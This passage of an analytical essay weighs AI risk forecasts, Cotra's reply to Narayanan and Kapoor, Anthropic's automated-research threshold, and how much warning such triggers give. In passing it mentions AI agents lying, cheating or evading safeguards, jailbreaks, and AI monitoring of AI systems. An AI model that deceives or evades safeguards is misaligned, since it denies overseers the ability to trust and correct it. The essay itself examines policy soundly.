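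Another way to estimate the risk is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones happen. No such theory exists for technological progress and government. The brain-based estimates of the computing power needed for human-level AI are much less reliable than asteroid models, and they don't address loss of control.

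Personal judgments of the risk from AI differ widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and a quarter of them gave at least 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave numbers close to zero. Even after months of debate, the top quarter of expert estimates were at least 100 times the bottom quarter of superforecaster estimates.

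Narayanan and Kapoor think a good forecasting record can't show whose judgment to trust about extinction. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over, and rare events provide almost no evidence about who overestimates their probability. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different events, reliably identifying the better one would take about a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

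Those numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. But nobody has a record of a thousand settled questions about such rare events in AI, so the practical conclusion is the same.

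Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that combining many estimates helps, because most forecasters may share a bias towards high numbers. They attribute this bias to who enters the field and to the wish to signal commitment to the cause. The logarithmic score may also push an unsure forecaster towards a higher number, because it sets no limit on the penalty for dismissing an event that then happens.

They conclude that governments should reject policies that make sense only if the risk is high, such as restricting AI development, and choose ones that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". They also want governments to get better at responding to new evidence.

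One reader objected that the uncertainty applies in both directions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident in their claim that restrictions would increase it. The reader thought policies should also help if the risk is high, and that seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that people who want to restrict freedom have the burden of proof, but this is a principle about when governments may act, not evidence that the risk is low. Someone who thinks governments also have a duty to prevent disasters could reasonably put the burden elsewhere.

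Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. A 1% risk that a cheap law would halve might be a very good reason to pass that law, unlike a 10% risk that no law could reduce. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that capability forecasts include how timelines would change under different policies.

### Cotra's reply

Ajeya Cotra strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the risk but accepts more of their argument than most people who are as worried as she is. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compares science to a court. Courts exclude rumors about a defendant, even though rumors can be informative, because rules that everybody has to follow protect against bias and abuse. Science also has conservative rules about which evidence counts. These rules make science slower than an ideal reasoner, but they let people with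 very different starting beliefs agree on some facts.

Cotra concedes that arguments about superintelligence are speculative and that society is right to distinguish speculation from established science. Cotra guesses that if governments relaxed their scientific standards, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI carefully.

Speculative arguments can be correct, and waiting for proof can take too long. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, but scientists took roughly another 80 years to reach a consensus. Cotra thinks a similar delay with AI has a serious chance of being fatal, because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it. For example, METR found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers slightly slower. When it tested tools from late 2025, some participants were reluctant to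 work without AI, which spoiled the experiment.

Cotra still hopes that scientists can agree quickly enough to support serious technical standards. Researchers can now study thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating or evading safeguards, and see whose predictions come true. Unlike tobacco or climate change, AI may also speed up research into its own dangers. The essay doesn't say how likely this is to work, an important omission that a reader asked Cotra about.

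This reply shows that scientific caution can be harmful, but it doesn't make anyone's risk estimate more reliable. Cotra could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor on funding better measurement immediately, but they would still disagree about what governments should do if the evidence isn't ready in time.

### How much of this applies to capability dates

The argument is much weaker against forecasts of benchmark scores, because forecasters have many past cases and a measured trend to work from, and they soon find out whether they were right. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a good record of predicting AI milestones is evidence of skill at predicting later ones.

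They also recommend trusting superforecasters over AI experts, if anyone, because training in forecasting usually improves accuracy more than knowledge of the subject does. That advice has turned out to be poor for AI capabilities, since superforecasters underestimated progress by more than experts did.

More of the argument applies to forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, where nobody has a track record and definitions differ. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the 96%, but only because the Metaculus question defined parity by graduate exams in math, physics and computer science. They thought exam results were weak evidence of whether AI would replace workers.

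However, people choosing a plan can tolerate more error in a forecast of when a capability will arrive than in an estimate of extinction risk. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's probabilities of an intelligence explosion before 2029 differ by a factor of about two and a half, and the mixed plan does fairly well under both. When estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of 100, a policy that looks essential under one may look absurd under the other.

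Whether a decision needs public justification also depends on who is making it. A student can choose a thesis topic on a hunch. A researcher who asks a government to restrict other people's work needs reasons those people could accept, however good the researcher's forecasting record is.

### Acting when AI crosses a threshold

A company or government can commit to act when AI crosses a measured threshold, rather than on a chosen date. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, has such a threshold for AI-accelerated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the policy and Anthropic's filings for its share sale. One of the two ways Anthropic can meet the threshold is with a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic doesn't think such a model is close.

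The other is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have before. Automated research must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even more acceleration if it continues. Anthropic doesn't have to observe the doubling first, because expecting it also counts.

Within about two weeks, Anthropic and outside researchers took several positions on whether it had met this threshold.

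| Date in 2026 | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Anthropic's original filing | It might notice a major acceleration only afterwards |
| November 2 | First amendment | This had happened before, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's review | Anthropic had plausibly crossed it by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned against this |
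| November 6 | Cotra | Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already |
| November 9 | Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model didn't meet it, but the assessment was uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment | Anthropic had met it, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

These positions are more compatible than they look, because some concern one model, some concern July, and the last depends on models that didn't exist yet. A trigger is supposed to reduce reliance on forecasts, but Anthropic declared this one met because of a forecast. It had a good reason to do so, because by the time faster progress appears in benchmarks, the research that caused it has already happened.

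Outsiders can't check that forecast. Zinner notes that the filing leaves out which future models are meant and how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them. METR had estimated a doubling, but Anthropic also redacted forecasts for future models. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who oversees the scaling policy, agreed that AI was speeding up research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

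It's also unclear how much will change now that Anthropic has met the threshold, because a threshold with no firm response attached mostly commits a company to reconsidering its plans. Zinner reports that Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to watch for dangerous behavior by staff and AI systems, and test models' alignment more systematically. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them unilaterally.

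The organization that sets a threshold can also change it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the recent changes to its policy. The change may well have been an improvement, because the current threshold covers substantial acceleration before full automation. METR (2026) had objected in a May review that the argument in Anthropic's previous report overlooked this possibility. Still, a company that can change its own threshold is less constrained than one that needs an outsider's agreement.

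Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder for METR to measure, just when thresholds depend on them.

Sarma and colleagues advise against triggers that set off an automatic response. AI has passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks designed to last for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They think it's too hard to specify in advance which capability will matter or what the right response will be. They prefer triggers that prompt a reassessment, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks or automating more than half of AI research.

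The drawback of that flexibility is that a company may have billions of dollars at stake when it reassesses, and it can usually find a reason to continue. A reasonable compromise would be to make the review automatic, with outside evaluators and a public decision by a fixed date, without fixing the response in advance.

### How much warning a trigger gives

A trigger works only if the time between crossing the threshold and reaching the danger is longer than the time people need to notice the crossing and then prepare. People need a forecast to judge whether it will be.

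Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one preparation that took seven and a half months. On February 19, 2026, Anthropic set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. The method had to match all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. Anthropic finished on October 6, almost three months early.

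Suppose a similar safeguard takes 7.5 months and people need three months to notice that AI has crossed the threshold, so they need 10.5 months of warning. If the relevant capability doubles every four months, it will grow about sixfold in that time, so the threshold has to be at about a sixth of the dangerous level. If the doubling time falls to two months, it will grow about 38-fold, and the threshold has to be at about 1/38 of that level. Someone who set the threshold at a sixth and didn't foresee the faster pace would get only half the warning they needed.

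If Anthropic really crossed its threshold by July 15, it took almost four months to say so. Cotra and Mowshowitz both think a naive extrapolation puts AI less than a year from a decisive change, which Cotra describes as superintelligence and Mowshowitz as full recursive self-improvement. If such a change came 12 months after the crossing, a four-month delay would leave eight months, barely longer than Anthropic needed for that one safeguard. The plan fails if their extrapolation is right, though it may be far too fast.

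Different policies also need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues think security measures should respond to demonstrated capabilities, even before a company sells the model. Help for workers can respond to actual job losses, but governments need years to build retraining programs and improve unemployment insurance. They have to start before the losses occur, so they can't avoid forecasting altogether.

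### Plans that survive either outcome

Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility, and therefore considers a plan bad if it needs more time than that. Mowshowitz also objects to plans that assume the decisive events will happen in 2027 and have no fallback if they don't.

A ten-year student program fails the first requirement if it's the entire plan, and spending all of a fund by the end of 2027 fails the second. A law that requires outside evaluation now and imposes speed limits only when AI research accelerates further could meet both, if officials can measure the acceleration in time.

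These requirements make more sense for the whole field than for each person in it. One researcher can reasonably spend ten years on a difficult problem if enough others are preparing for 2027. If everyone had to divide their time equally, the field might lose some of its most useful specialists.

Choosing a robust plan can also mean giving up value. If a researcher in the earlier example were 80% sure that AI was coming soon, urgent work would be worth 8.4 and the mixed plan 6.8, so requiring a fallback would sacrifice 1.6. That loss may be acceptable given how wrong forecasts can be, but a researcher with strong evidence shouldn't always choose the middle option.

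The first requirement may also be impossible to meet with technical research alone. Mowshowitz says he hasn't seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027, and concludes that people need more time. For anyone who agrees, preparing for short timelines includes trying to delay superintelligence.

### When public deadlines pass

A public forecast of imminent danger can damage its author's credibility even if it was reasonable. Suppose a listener thinks there's a 50% chance that a group of forecasters is good. If they are, superintelligence has a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and if they aren't, it has a 5% chance. If it doesn't arrive by then, the listener's confidence in the group should fall only to 42%. But if the listener took the forecast as a flat prediction that superintelligence would arrive, of the kind that good forecasters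 get right 90% of the time, that confidence should fall to about 10%.

A failed forecast can also damage the credibility of researchers who didn't make it, because few outsiders know who predicted what. A safety researcher whose median forecast is 2035 may be blamed for someone else's prediction of 2027. The lost credibility could matter most if AI became dangerous a few years later, after policymakers had decided that the warnings were false.

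Sarma and colleagues consider it healthy that Kokotajlo moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, and think the difference matters little in practice to decision-makers. The second point is fair for a government building expertise it will need in either case. It's less true for someone who left a degree because of the earlier date, or for a politician who remembers the title *AI 2027* but not the distribution behind it.

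Advocates can reduce this harm by giving probabilities and saying in advance when they will review them, as Valentine proposed for January 2028. They can also argue for measures that don't need a date, such as outside testing. But refusing to give any dates would also do harm, since a listener who never hears that AI might soon be dangerous has little reason to prepare quickly.

Forecasters should also say how they assume people will respond to the forecast. If companies or governments slow AI development because of a warning about 2028, what it warned of may not happen that year. People who heard only the date would then think the forecast was wrong, even though the warning had worked.
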